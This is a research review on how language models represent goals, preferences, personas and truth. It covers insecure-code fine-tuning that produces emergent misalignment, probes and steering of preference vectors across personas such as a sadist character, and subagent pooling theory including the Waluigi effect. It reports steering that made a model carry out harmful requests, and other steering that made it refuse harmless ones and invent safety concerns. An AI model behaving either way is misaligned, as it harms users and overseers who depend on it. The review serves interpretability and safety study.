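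For one of the models, Qwen3-235B, they recorded its activity in response to 1,000 character descriptions and calculated the participation ratio across the characters. At the last layer, the ratio was 10.5% lower after fine-tuning on insecure code than before, a drop about 7 percentage points larger than after secure code. Averaged over all 94 layers, the difference between the two kinds of training was only half a percentage point. Each result comes from a single training run, and both fine-tuned versions of Qwen3 gave much less coherent open-ended answers, scoring about 50 out of 100 for coherence compared with 99 before fine-tuning.

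The ratio can fall when characters move further apart along a single direction, so the lower ratio doesn't necessarily mean that many characters merged into one agent. For example, if the variance across characters is 2, 1 and 1 along three directions, the ratio is 2.67. If the first variance doubles to 4 and the others stay the same, the ratio falls to 2, even though no difference between the characters has disappeared. Something like this may have happened here, since the average answers of different characters moved 70% further apart after insecure training.

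Costa and Vicente think the training blurs the distinctions the model uses to keep characters apart. Their results suggest that emergent misalignment involves more than selecting a villain. If training had moved every character the same distance in an evil direction, the ratio would not have changed. The insecure models' moral views also differed from a villain's. The original models gave low ratings to care and fairness when they played toxic characters, but most of the insecure models, answering as themselves, rated every moral value highly.

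Insecure training also made answers less repeatable, with the same character often answering the same question differently. Greater unity should have had the opposite effect, because an agent's goals should make its behaviour easier to predict. In GPT-4o, repeated answers differed by at least four points on the five-point range in 109 of 3,000 combinations of character and question after insecure training, compared with 2 after secure training and none before.

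## Goal and preference representations in language models

A persona is a manner and a set of values, while a goal is an outcome that behaviour tends towards even when the route to it changes. The same persona can pursue many goals. For example, a model with a pirate persona can look for treasure or help a user book a train. Persona vectors track traits, so they do not identify what a model is trying to achieve at a given moment.

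Decoding a goal from a model's activity shows only that the model represents the goal. Showing that the goal drives the model's behaviour requires an intervention that redirects the behaviour towards a different goal, and experiments with language models have produced much less of this second kind of evidence.

### A goal square and a useless key

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* looked for both kinds of evidence in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI that reasons in text before it answers. The model saw a map of a grid, with one token for each square, and had to reach a goal square one step at a time. The grids measured 7 to 15 squares on a side and ranged from open rooms to mazes. Because the map showed the whole grid, the researchers could work out the best moves exactly and compare the model's moves with them.

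The model's moves were optimal 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. The rate fell from 100% in open rooms to 66.6% in the densest mazes. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. One would expect performance to depend on difficulty but not on layout if the system is trying to reach the goal and sometimes miscalculates.

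The researchers then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal. Without the door, the key had no use, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. In a third set of grids, two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The model collected the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal slightly less often than on the same grids without a key (71.4% against 75.5%), but with about 100 runs of each kind, that gap could easily be due to chance.

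The researchers suggest that training on text about games taught the model to associate keys with progress, and that this association conflicts with the goal in the prompt. If so, two goal-like processes would be competing. A single goal could also explain the detours, because the prompt described what keys and doors do, and a cautious planner might collect a key in case it needed one. Telling the model that the key is useless would help distinguish these explanations. A planner should then ignore the key, but a model with a learned attraction to keys should still detour for it.

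### From a decoded map to a move

To find out what the model represented, the researchers trained probes on its activity at three formatting tokens just before it began to reason. Each probe received this activity and the coordinates of a square, and predicted whether the square contained the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. A small neural network probe labelled about 70% of squares correctly. On grids where the neural network probe reached 75.7%, a linear probe reached 39.1%, so most of this information is not encoded linearly. The decoded maps nearly always marked the true goal square as a goal, but they often marked its neighbours too. The single best guess was on average less than two squares from the true position, even on the largest grids.

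If the model acts on an inaccurate internal map, some of its mistakes should be optimal moves on that map. Averaged over grid sizes, 82.5% of its moves were optimal on the decoded map, compared with about 87% on the true grid, so the true grid predicted its moves better overall. But among the moves that were wrong on the true grid, 57.9% were optimal on the decoded map. The researchers conclude that many failures come from an inaccurate representation of the grid, not from a lack of goal-directedness. Some of this agreement must be due to chance, since there are only four possible moves and two are often equally good. Comparing the moves with randomly blurred maps would show how much.

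A model can represent the position of the goal square without having the goal of reaching it. A model instructed to avoid the square would also need to represent its position, and the same probe could find that representation.

Plans are more relevant to a search for goals. Another decoder, trained to predict the model's next ten moves all at once, got the first move right 41.5% of the time from activity before the reasoning and 66.5% from activity after it, compared with 25% for guessing. From activity before the reasoning, it predicted all of the first five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. Longer plans and the map, however, were harder to decode after the reasoning. A probe for a goal could therefore fail later in the same turn because the information has changed form, even if the model is still heading for the same square.

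Intervening on the model's activity was much less successful than decoding it. The researchers ran the model on a second grid, in which the agent or the goal was in a different place, and copied activity from that run into the original one. Copying one layer's activity at the formatting tokens, where the probes had found the map, did not change the model's moves. The moves changed only when the researchers copied activity from every layer, either at the grid tokens or at the token just before the move.

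Neither successful intervention provides much evidence about a goal. Replacing the activations at every layer for the grid's tokens is almost the same as showing the model a different grid, and replacing them at every layer just before the move is close to giving it the answer. Because the model can still attend to the original grid, the decoded map may be one of several copies, or a by-product that the model never uses. By contrast, editing the decoded plan in the Sokoban networks made them push the box along the other route.

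### Fitting a model's choices to one set of values

In the grid experiment, the prompt supplied the goal. Preferences that a model shows without being given a goal would be better candidates for a persistent goal state. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for such preferences in 23 language models, using a list of 500 outcomes such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They asked each model which of two outcomes it would prefer and required it to answer only "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders and sampled several answers to estimate the probability of each choice.

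They then fitted a utility function, which gives every outcome a score, much as Brown and Young scored the objects in their mazes. To allow for inconsistent answers, they treated the utility of each outcome as a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The model should then choose x over y with probability

Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. Suppose the mean for x is 1 higher than the mean for y. If both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x 84% of the time. If both are 2, the answers are noisier and the figure falls to 69%.

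Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to language models' choices and found that these utilities predicted new choices better in more capable models. More capable models also had fewer cyclic preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Two of the eight possible results of three comparisons are cycles, so random answers would produce one 25% of the time. For the largest models, the rate was below 1%. Larger models were also more decisive, and they valued a gamble at closer to the average of its possible outcomes, as the standard theory of rational choice requires. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that these models have value systems "in a meaningful sense".

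That the choices are orderly seems clear. Whether they reveal goals depends partly on how the questions were asked.

Suppose a model picks the first option 90% of the time, whatever it is. If it is asked to choose between x and y in both orders, it will choose x 90% of the time when x comes first and 10% of the time when x comes second. The average of 50% looks like indifference. Averaging keeps this habit from distorting the ranking, but it also hides how often the habit decided the answer. This matters because a preference that reverses when the options are swapped is unlikely to reflect a goal.

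*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) cites a warning from Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell that question format substantially affects what studies of model preferences measure. Mazeika's format had no option for "no preference", so a model with a weak but consistent preference would give the same answer every time and look as decisive as one with a strong preference.

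**Small leanings can look enormous.** In the best-known result from *Utility Engineering*, GPT-4o seemed willing to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues had modelled the utility of N lives as

a × ln(N) + b.

If a is the same for both countries, the exchange rate is e^(Δb/a), where Δb is the gap in b. With a gap of 0.5 and a equal to 1, one life trades for about 1.6. If a is only 0.2, because the model's answers hardly depend on the number of lives, the same gap gives a rate of about 12. When a is small, a slight shift in b caused by wording could therefore produce a very large ratio. The bias may still be real, but the ratio is a bad measure of its strength.

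In the same study, Mazeika and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B answer as more than 30 politicians and other political figures, and fitted utilities to those answers too. One network can evidently produce many sets of preferences, so an orderly ranking may describe the character that is answering, by default the assistant, rather than the network as a whole.

Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether models act on their rankings. They asked open questions, such as which painting from a museum the model would save from a fire, and checked whether it named the option with the highest utility. The largest models did so a little over 60% of the time. Probes could read the utilities from the activity of large models almost as accurately as the fitted function could predict the models' choices. This is again evidence that the activity contains the information, but no intervention showed that the information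 determines the choice.

### A preference direction that changes with the character

Gilg and colleagues performed that intervention and tested several characters. They had Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B choose which of two tasks to carry out, from a pool of 6,000 that included everyday requests, mathematics problems and harmful questions. They fitted utilities to the choices, then trained a linear probe to predict a task's utility from the model's activity at the end of the user's message. On new tasks, the probe's predictions correlated with the measured utilities at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen. They call the direction the probe reads the "preference vector".

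A probe could do this well just by recognising topics, such as the harmful requests that the assistant ranks low. Gilg and colleagues therefore kept the tasks the same and changed the character. One of their prompts had the model play a sadist named Damien Kross. They inserted replies that fulfilled either a harmful request or a harmless one on the same topic, and measured activity along the preference vector at the end of each reply. Harmless replies scored 4.52 points higher than harmful ones for the assistant, but 1.15 points lower for Kross.

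A separate probe, trained on a different model's representation of the same text, still ranked the harmless replies higher when Kross was speaking, so the reversal probably reflects more than the text itself. However, in Qwen, and in Gemma at the end of the user's message, the gap shrank but did not reverse.

Finer changes gave similar results. The researchers gave Gemma a ten-sentence biography and altered one sentence so that the character was either fascinated or bored by some subject. In 36 of 40 comparisons, the probe picked out the task on that subject from 50 tasks. When they gave the model conflicting tastes, such as a love of mathematics and a hatred of cheese, and then a mathematics problem about cheese, the probe's scores tracked the model's later choices.

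To test whether the vector drives choices, Gilg and colleagues added it to the activations at one task's tokens and subtracted it at the other's. In Gemma, the probability of choosing the first task ranged from about 1% under the strongest steering against it to about 99% under the strongest steering towards it. A random vector of the same size had no effect. Similar steering had no comparable effect in Qwen, even though the probe was more accurate there.

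It is still uncertain what the preference vector does in Gemma. In the maze network, subtracting the cheese vector probably hid the cheese from the network without changing any desire for it. The preference vector might likewise make a task more noticeable rather than more attractive, and Gilg and colleagues say they cannot rule this out. They have stronger evidence against the suggestion that the vector merely makes the model obey its persona prompt. Using the vector to promote a helpful task made the Kross persona choose it, although his prompt says that helping people disgusts him.

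Steering the whole reply, without a choice between tasks, had broader effects. Positive steering raised the share of harmful requests that the default assistant carried out from 0% to 65%, and sometimes made it refuse work it considered beneath it. Negative steering made it refuse harmless requests and invent safety concerns. Positive steering also made Kross more cruel but did not measurably increase the assistant's cruelty, so testing the vector only on the assistant would not have revealed that effect. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports a related problem, that the direction for a trait such as assertiveness varies with the persona the model has adopted.

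### Truth directions also follow the role

A character's beliefs affect its actions as much as its preferences do. If truth had a fixed direction in activation space, researchers could use that direction as a reference point when everything else about a character changed. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found that the direction is not fixed in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They gave Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions with each possible answer already filled in, and trained a classifier on the activations at the answer to separate correct answers from incorrect ones.

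In the first test, the researchers told the model that it was "opposite day". After a few exchanges, the classifier scored wrong answers as more factual than right ones. It might have learned only to detect the answer that the conversation called for, so they trained a new classifier on both ordinary and opposite-day conversations. The new classifier had to find something that stayed the same in both.

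The new direction also reversed in longer conversations. In one script, a model described the spiritual power of chakras and ended by calling itself a god. Afterwards, wrong answers to questions about chakras scored as more factual than correct ones, while scores for general science questions stayed about the same. The model's accuracy on the chakra questions also fell from 77.8% to zero, but it still answered 95% of the general questions correctly.

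The role seems to matter more than the topic. When the script had two copies of a model argue about whether they were conscious, the scores reversed depending on which side was speaking. When the model had written a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, the scores hardly moved. The reversals were clear in the models with 27 and 12 billion parameters, but the scores changed little in the one with 4 billion. Lampinen and colleagues interpret the pattern as role-play, and doubt that the model's underlying knowledge or beliefs have changed.

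They tested only a few conversations, and because they measured activity after the answer, they could not tell whether the truth direction had produced that answer. In a separate experiment, they steered the model just before it answered, along a direction that normally made it say "yes". After the chakra conversation, the same steering made it say "no" more often to questions about chakras. In the conversation about consciousness, the steering had its usual effect. Steering that works in short tests may therefore fail or have the opposite effect later, and it is hard to predict when.

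Historical characters allow a stricter comparison. *When Roleplaying, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) applies truth probes to models playing characters such as Aristotle, who thought that the Sun orbits the Earth. The main contrast, described in the post *when role playing do models believe what they say*, is between statements that people of the character's time believed and statements on the same topic that they would have rejected. Both kinds are false today, so a difference in the probe's scores would reflect the character's beliefs rather than the truth.

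An early result suggests that such scores may have little to do with how the model arrives at its answer. Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, asked models from four families to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. The models accepted 41% to 89% of the falsehoods that people believed then, compared with 3% to 6% without the persona, and the truth probes' scores shifted to match. Removing the truth directions from the models' activity reduced the persona's effect on the answers by only 0% to 13%. If the persona had raised acceptance from 5% to 65%, a 13% reduction would still leave it at about 57%.

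A second probe, placed where the model produces its answer, correlated with that answer at 0.82 to 0.94, but it too accounted for only 1% to 18% of the effect. These findings, posted on 20 November 2026, are preliminary. Ghosh is fairly confident of the effect but less sure of the mechanism, and tested only linear probes. A nonlinear representation of truth, like the grid map that linear probes mostly missed, could still carry the persona's influence. For these models, the experiment does rule out treating a strong correlation between a probe and an answer as evidence that the answer depends on what the probe measures.

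### One evaluator or several agents with shared parts

Gilg's results on preferences have two natural interpretations. The first is that the network has a single mechanism that evaluates options, and each character supplies it with different values. The second is that the characters are separate agents that happen to share some machinery.

The case for a single mechanism is that the assistant's preference vector also predicts and steers the choices of other characters. Gilg and colleagues compared seven characters: the assistant, Kross, a mathematician, a strategist, a contrarian, a slacker and Aura. The assistant's probe made predictions that correlated with Kross's choices at 0.24, even though the two characters' utilities correlated at −0.15. A probe that had learned only what the assistant likes should have predicted Kross's choices worse than chance. In all 42 pairings, probes transferred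 better than the similarity of the characters' utilities would suggest, and in Gemma, steering along the assistant's vector controlled the choices of all six other characters.

However, a correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in Kross's preferences, so something else must account for much of what he likes. When the researchers trained a probe on one character and tested it on another, its predictions correlated more strongly with the first character's preferences (0.67) than with the second's (0.43). This could mean that the characters have partly separate mechanisms. It could also be a fault of the probe, which may have learned that the first character likes mathematics and kept scoring mathematics problems highly for the second.

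The directions for different characters also had an average cosine of only 0.09, which is only weak evidence for separate mechanisms. If two units always rise and fall together, a probe that reads only the first will make the same predictions as one that reads only the second, even though their directions are at right angles.

Results for characters built by fine-tuning are mixed. In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe from the ordinary model beat the same baseline for all 11 fine-tuned characters. But when Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen into a sadist, the assistant's probe correlated at −0.10 with the sadist's preferences, and the sadist's probe correlated at 0.05 with the assistant's preferences. Fine-tuning may have built a new evaluator, or the larger model may represent its characters more separately even without fine-tuning. The Qwen experiment differed from the Llama one in both the model and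 the kind of character, so the results don't show which explanation is right.

Neither reading requires a hidden agent behind the characters. If one existed and its preferences affected every character's choices, probes trained on different characters might all have been biased towards the same preferences. Gilg and colleagues looked for such a bias and found no clear sign of one. The probes did not share a bias towards the assistant's preferences either, since the leftover pattern in their predictions was slightly closer to the mathematician's. But the test could miss a hidden goal that had no bearing on whether to write a poem or solve an equation.

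The characters could share an evaluator and still be separate agents. The networks that Driscoll and colleagues studied used the same ring of memory states for tasks that required opposite responses. The characters could similarly use one evaluator for opposed values, and an observer would need to predict which values are in force.

The reversal in Gemma was only partial, since Kross's preference for harm was about a quarter as large as the assistant's preference for harmlessness. The model may have adopted the Kross character only weakly, or the assistant's evaluation may have stayed active and cancelled part of his, which would mean that two characters' values were competing at the same time. A single score for each reply cannot distinguish these explanations, and a mouse's position on the goal dimension has the same limitation.

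## Signatures that would tell one agent from many

Many of the experiments so far produce a single score that could mean either one weak goal or two strong ones cancelling out. The table below lists the main cases and the hypotheses about goals that each one does not rule out. "Single" means a persistent single goal state, and "competition" means simultaneous competition.

| System | Measurement | Finding | Hypotheses that survive |
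|---|---|---|---|
| Immobilised worms | Calcium signals from 107 to 131 head neurons, reduced with PCA | Activity follows one loop of motor commands | All three, because the loop shows switching between actions only |
| Zebrafish larvae among live prey | Brain-wide calcium imaging | Fish alternate between hunting and exploring for minutes at a time | Switching, perhaps in the service of one higher goal |
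| Hungry and thirsty mice | Spikes before each offer, and stimulation of thirst neurons | Activity settles on food or water in advance and predicts the choice | Switching fits best, but competition could occur in unrecorded regions |
| Maze-solving network | Replacing and steering internal activity | Both the cheese and the corner attract the simulated mouse | Single or competition |
| Sokoban networks | Probes, edits and cut connections | Rival routes are active together until one suppresses the other | Competition between plans, possibly under a single goal |
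| Chat models playing 275 roles | Average activity along the Assistant Axis | Models start near the assistant and drift away easily | All three for goals, but a single persistent character is unlikely |
| Models fine-tuned on harmful answers | Steering and retraining | A few directions control broad misbehaviour | All three, because training changed the network itself |
| GPT-OSS-20B on grids | Moves, and maps decoded from activity | The model reaches its goal but makes detours for a useless key | Single or competition |
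| Gemma 3 27B choosing tasks as different characters | A preference vector, read and steered | One character's vector partly works for the others | All three, since playing each role well could be a single goal |

Every case is consistent with more than one hypothesis. In most of them, the experimenters did not put two goals in conflict while recording enough activity to measure both. The mouse study did, but its goal dimension measured only the difference between the two goals.

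### Six signatures

Researchers could look for at least six signs of how a network's goals are organised. Each sign has another possible explanation that the others can help rule out, so an experiment should combine several.

| Signature | Persistent single goal state | Switching | Simultaneous competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity before the options appear | The goal pattern is the same whatever the system goes on to choose | One goal's pattern is present and predicts the choice | Both patterns are present, and the stronger one predicts the choice |
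| Run lengths | Runs last as long as the circumstances that favour them | Long runs can end abruptly while circumstances stay the same | Choices vary from trial to trial, unless the winner keeps suppressing the loser |
| Dependence on the path taken | The same circumstances lead to the same choice | The choice depends on which goal was already in force | The past matters only if winning strengthens a goal |
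| Pushing one goal | A push affects everything that the goal serves | Small pushes fade, and large ones change the goal | Weakening one goal gradually increases the other's influence |
| Transfer to new contexts | One direction works everywhere | A goal's direction drives behaviour only where that goal is in force | Each goal's direction has some effect everywhere, even when the goal loses |
| Compromise outcomes | Compromises occur when they serve the one goal best | Compromises are no likelier than under one of the goals alone | Compromises can be likelier than under either goal alone |

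### Reading a choice before the options appear

In the mice, neural activity recorded before an odour announced the offer predicted whether they would eat or drink. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found something similar in two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. Each model received a request and a list of software tools, wrote out its reasoning, and then either called a tool or replied without one. A linear probe predicted this decision from the model's activity before it wrote the first word of reasoning. Given one case that ended in a tool call and one that did not, the probe ranked the tool-call case as the more likely to end in a call more than 90% of the time.

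The researchers then steered the models along the difference between the average activity in the two kinds of case. At the strongest settings, this reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the test and which way they steered. Steering along a direction from an unrelated decision reversed none. When they steered Qwen towards a tool call after a request to play "Baby Shark", it used the only tool available, a volume control, and set the volume to 100.

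However, the models had already received their options, because the prompt contained both the request and the tools. The probe may have detected how well the tools suited the request, which would be like recording from the mice after the odour. A stricter test would put the same neutral passage before the options in every session, so that any difference in activity during the passage would have to come from earlier in the session.

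Finding the goal that lost is harder. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) tried to decode the path that a language model had not chosen in simple symbolic environments. In the main test, which required correct answers for both environments in a pair, the probe succeeded on 2.0% of 293 pairs, compared with 19.5% for a baseline that used only the text and the model's choice. A follow-up had a flaw that could also affect work on goals. When there are few candidates, a probe that recognises the chosen path can identify the other by elimination.

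Sion then built pairs of environments in which the model's choice and its stored activity for each candidate were identical, but the correct answer about the unchosen paths differed. A decoder that used only the shared information would have to give the same answer for both environments in a pair, so it could be right at most half the time. The probe was right 52.1% of the time, which could easily be chance. As Sion points out, this failure does not show that the model had no representation of the unchosen paths.

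With only two goals, a probe that detects the winner also identifies the loser, so evidence of competition has to come from how strongly the losing goal is active. The timing of that activity matters too. Sion describes a 2007 study by Johnson and Redish in which rats paused at a junction, and the position decoded from their brain cells ran ahead along one route and then along the other. Averaging over the whole pause would make both routes look active at the same time.

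### Runs and the path taken

Long runs of the same choice are an unreliable sign of switching between goals because their length depends heavily on noise. In the landscape that Richman and colleagues fitted to their mice, more noise produces more frequent switches and shorter runs. With too little noise, the activity stays in one well, and the animal would seem to have a single persistent goal even though the other well is still there. Run length therefore measures how easily activity crosses between goals, but not how many goals there are.

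Language models can also produce runs by reading their earlier choices in the transcript and repeating them. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026), a probe could decode gpt-oss-20b's choices over many rounds of a game, and the network's activity moved between regions linked to different choices much as a behavioural model with a memory predicted. But the probe was about as accurate at layer 1 as at its best layer, and at such an early layer it may mainly have picked up the written record of earlier rounds. Removing or reversing that record would show how much of a run comes from copying.

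Path dependence is easiest to measure by gradually changing the circumstances and then reversing the change. *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (2026) did this with an agent's emotional tone, which fell during a conversation and later recovered. The area between the falling and recovering curves measured how much the tone depended on its past. The area was zero for an agent without memory, 4.36 for one with simple memory, and 21.19 for one whose memory had strong inertia.

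The experimenters had added this memory from outside the language model, and the measure detected path dependence where they had put it, so the study is a useful check on the measure. But the memory was a single variable that changed slowly, with no rival goals. Researchers can distinguish slow change from two stable states by holding the circumstances constant and waiting. If the gap between two histories shrinks by 10% each turn, 12% will be left after 20 turns. If the histories have led to different stable states, most of the gap will remain.

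Conversations that start differently can also converge on the same end state. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, copies of a model debated 20 controversial topics for up to 20 turns each. Each model's final replies were more similar to one another than to those of the closest other model. When two different models debated, one often influenced the other more. Claude Haiku pulled its partners towards its own usual end state, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily moved. These results suggest one basin of attraction per model, but the researchers measured the text of the replies, so the basins may reflect style. A score that compares models with one another also would not reveal two separate end states within one model.

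### Pushing one goal and moving it elsewhere

Gupta, Krier and Matlin (2026), in *When Goals Leak Across Relationships*, placed two opposed goals in one conversation and erased each separately. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct advised two clients, for example one who wanted cash at short notice and one who wanted long-term growth. When deciding for one client, the model could pick an option that suited that client, one that suited the other, or a mixture. The researchers counted only cases in which the model had chosen correctly for the client when the other was absent. With both present, it chose the other client's option in 11.3% of 150 decisions and the mixture in 10.7%.

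They then erased the saved values for the other client's goal from the KV cache in layers 12 to 20. On average, this doubled the odds of the current client's option over the other client's. Erasing the current client's own goal at selected attention heads cut those odds by about 40%. Both goals therefore influenced the same decision, which is necessary for simultaneous competition.

But erasing a goal from the cache is much like deleting a sentence from the prompt, so OLMo might still have a single goal, to serve whoever is asking, and sometimes confuse what the two clients want. The cheese vector in the maze network raised a similar doubt. Erasing the other client's goal corrected only 23 of the 166 decisions that had gone against the current client, so other sources caused much of the interference.

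Changes in the options' probabilities also don't show that one goal had been suppressing the other. Suppose three options have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and an intervention halves the weight of the second. Rescaling the probabilities to add up to 100% raises the first to 71%, although nothing has strengthened it. Evidence of suppression would have to come from the internal patterns for the two goals.

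The experiment also shows that transfer is easy to misread. A probe trained on some scenarios could tell which client a goal belonged to in new ones, scoring 0.982 at layer 15, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This probe tracked who had the goal, whereas a direction for the goal itself should respond to a wish for ready cash whichever client has it. Gupta and colleagues ran every scenario a second time with the goals exchanged, and a similar design could test for such a direction. Even then, a direction may transfer because several goals rely on the same mechanism, as Gemma's characters seem to share an evaluator.

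### Compromises and pooled subagents

A system that pursues one goal at a time has little reason to partly satisfy two, so compromises are a promising sign of competition between goals. But a single reply can be misleading. In *Who is In Charge?* (2025), a system prompt required a reply entirely in French, and the user required one entirely in English. The model normally wrote a long post in French. After steering, it wrote in English that it could respond only in French, which partly satisfies both requirements. With the languages swapped, the unsteered model began in French and drifted into English. That reply also contains both languages, but it looks more like a switch partway through than a compromise.

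The probabilities of different outcomes are more informative. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2026) represents an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes. An agent that wants food gives a high probability to outcomes in which it eats, and its actions make those outcomes likely. Several subagents can combine into a larger agent in two ways.

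In linear pooling, the probability of each outcome is the weighted average of the subagents' probabilities. This is the same as picking one subagent at random, according to the weights, and letting it decide alone. It corresponds to switching. In logarithmic pooling, the system multiplies the subagents' probabilities after raising each to the power of its weight:

P(o) = P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ × … ÷ Z.

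The weights β add up to 1, and Z rescales the results so that the probabilities do too. Here every subagent affects every decision, as in simultaneous competition. A subagent that gives an outcome almost no probability comes close to vetoing it.

Suppose that one subagent mainly wants food, another mainly wants water, and both would accept a little of each.

| | Food | Some of each | Water |
|---|---|---|---|
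| Food subagent | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Water subagent | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| Taking turns equally | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Acting jointly by logarithmic pooling | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

With equal weights, the joint value for food is √(0.70 × 0.05), or 0.187, and water has the same value. The value for some of each is √(0.25 × 0.25), or 0.25. Dividing each by their total, 0.624, gives the last row. The compromise is now the most likely outcome, although neither subagent ranks it first.

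If a system only takes turns between the same two subagents, its chance of choosing a compromise when both goals are present is an average of its chances with each goal alone, so it can't be higher than the larger of the two. A higher chance would be strong evidence against this kind of switching, but not against a single goal. An agent whose only aim is to stay healthy would also choose some food and some water when it was both hungry and thirsty.

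### What the theorems prove

Lee and colleagues also ask when subagents would benefit from joining together. A subagent's score for an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it assigns to that outcome. In the example, each subagent's expected score is −0.75 if it has sole control, −1.60 if the two take turns and −1.56 if they pool their probabilities logarithmically. Pooling is slightly better than taking turns, but each subagent would still score better with sole control.

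Linear pooling provably can never benefit one subagent without harming another. When there are only two outcomes, the same is true of logarithmic pooling, because the pooled probability always lies between those of the two subagents. If one subagent gives an outcome 60% and the other gives it 90%, the logarithmic pool gives it about 79%. The first subagent gains because an outcome it favours becomes more likely, and the second loses because that outcome becomes less likely than it had estimated.

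With three or more outcomes, all the subagents can gain. For example, subagents with probabilities (0.09, 0.90, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.90, 0.09) pool to about (0.03, 0.94, 0.03), and each one's expected score rises from −0.36 to −0.32. Both gain because they already agree on the best outcome and pooling makes it more likely. In other groups, at least one member loses whatever weights are used. A subagent can also gain from joining a group while one of its own parts loses.

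Another theorem concerns the "Waluigi effect", the observation that training a model to have a good character can make an opposite one easier to bring out. Lee and colleagues assume that a benevolent subagent gains weight while the system's overall behaviour hardly changes. They show that an opposed subagent must then gain weight too, unless a subagent similar to the benevolent one loses weight. The result depends largely on the assumption about overall behaviour, because the model can only act as before if something cancels the added benevolence. That assumption may not hold for training meant to change behaviour.

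An experiment needs more than two options to reveal a compromise. The mice had only two, so their choices could not have revealed one.

### One distribution, many possible subagents

The same mathematics makes it hard to say which subagents a system has. Lee and colleagues prove that any distribution in which every outcome is possible can be split into any number of different subagents. For two subagents with equal weights, one can choose the first freely, then get the second by squaring the system's probabilities, dividing them by those of the first subagent, and rescaling the results to sum to 1. The joint agent with probabilities of (0.30, 0.40, 0.30) could therefore also consist of subagents with (0.60, 0.20, 0.20) and (0.11, 0.57, 0.32).

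Requiring every subagent to gain would exclude some splits, but if any split meets this requirement, infinitely many do, because small changes to two subagents can cancel out.

The problem is worse in language models. Their last step adds up contributions to each possible token's score and converts the totals into probabilities. Lee and colleagues point out that this is a form of logarithmic pooling. Any part of the network that contributes to the scores could therefore count as a subagent, even one that only makes repeated commas less likely.

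The objection therefore rules out counting subagents from a system's output alone. Lee and colleagues say that their subagents need not correspond to a particular circuit or persona. But researchers can identify candidate subagents independently. They could measure a model's choices under each of two goals separately, then test whether pooling the two distributions predicts its choices when both goals are present. Since only the relative weight would be free to vary, a choice among three options would give one prediction that could fail, and a choice among five would give three.

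### Committees that refuse to swap

Another theory of subagents starts with systems that have no utility function because they can't rank all their options on a single scale. In *Why Subagents?*, John Wentworth argued that such a system can still avoid exploitation, and that any system that does can be described as a committee whose members each have a utility function and a veto. Wentworth and David Lorell revisit this argument in *Why Not Subagents?*.

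In Wentworth and Lorell's example, John and David share a pizza and exchange it for another only if both prefer the new one. John ranks pepperoni above mushroom and mushroom above anchovy, while David ranks anchovy above pepperoni and pepperoni above mushroom. The pair will exchange mushroom for pepperoni, but one of them vetoes any exchange between anchovy and either of those two. A single ranking would have to place anchovy level with both mushroom and pepperoni, which is impossible because the pair prefers pepperoni to mushroom, so the pair's preferences are incomplete.

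The order of offers now matters. If the pair start with plain cheese, they end up with whichever of anchovy and pepperoni they are offered first. So a committee can produce path dependence even though its members' preferences never change. This doesn't describe the mice well, because such a committee would never exchange pepperoni for anchovy, whereas the mice switched between food and water even when their needs were roughly balanced. The theory also concerns only behaviour, and a single mechanism that is reluctant to give up what it has could make the same choices.

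Wentworth has since changed his mind, and he and Lorell now argue that such committees tend to merge. John could agree not to veto a move from mushroom to anchovy if David agrees not to veto one from anchovy to pepperoni. Together, these moves replace some mushroom pizzas with pepperoni, which both prefer. If the two promises would affect different numbers of pizzas, chance can make the bargain fair. For example, John's promise might turn 20 mushroom pizzas into anchovy, while David's would turn 40 anchovy pizzas into pepperoni. If David's promise takes effect with a probability of one half, the expected number of anchovy pizzas stays the same, and pepperoni replaces mushroom on 20 pizzas on average. Continued bargaining would lead to a complete ranking and so to a single utility function.

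Wentworth and Lorell list several weak points in this argument. The members may disagree about which offers are likely, new information may change what an option is worth to them, or the bargaining may break down. The basic version also assumes that members plan ahead when they make the contract but not when they trade.

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, a reply by Petersen, denies that incomplete preferences are wasteful. Petersen proves that an agent can avoid sure losses and missed sure gains without completing its preferences, as long as it compares whole plans and never picks one that is clearly worse than another it could have followed. In one illustration, a hungry and thirsty mule can't compare hay with water, so it arbitrarily picks the hay and walks towards it. An observer can soon predict where the mule will end up, but would be wrong to conclude that it prefers hay. Activity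 that settles on one goal in advance could be misread in the same way.

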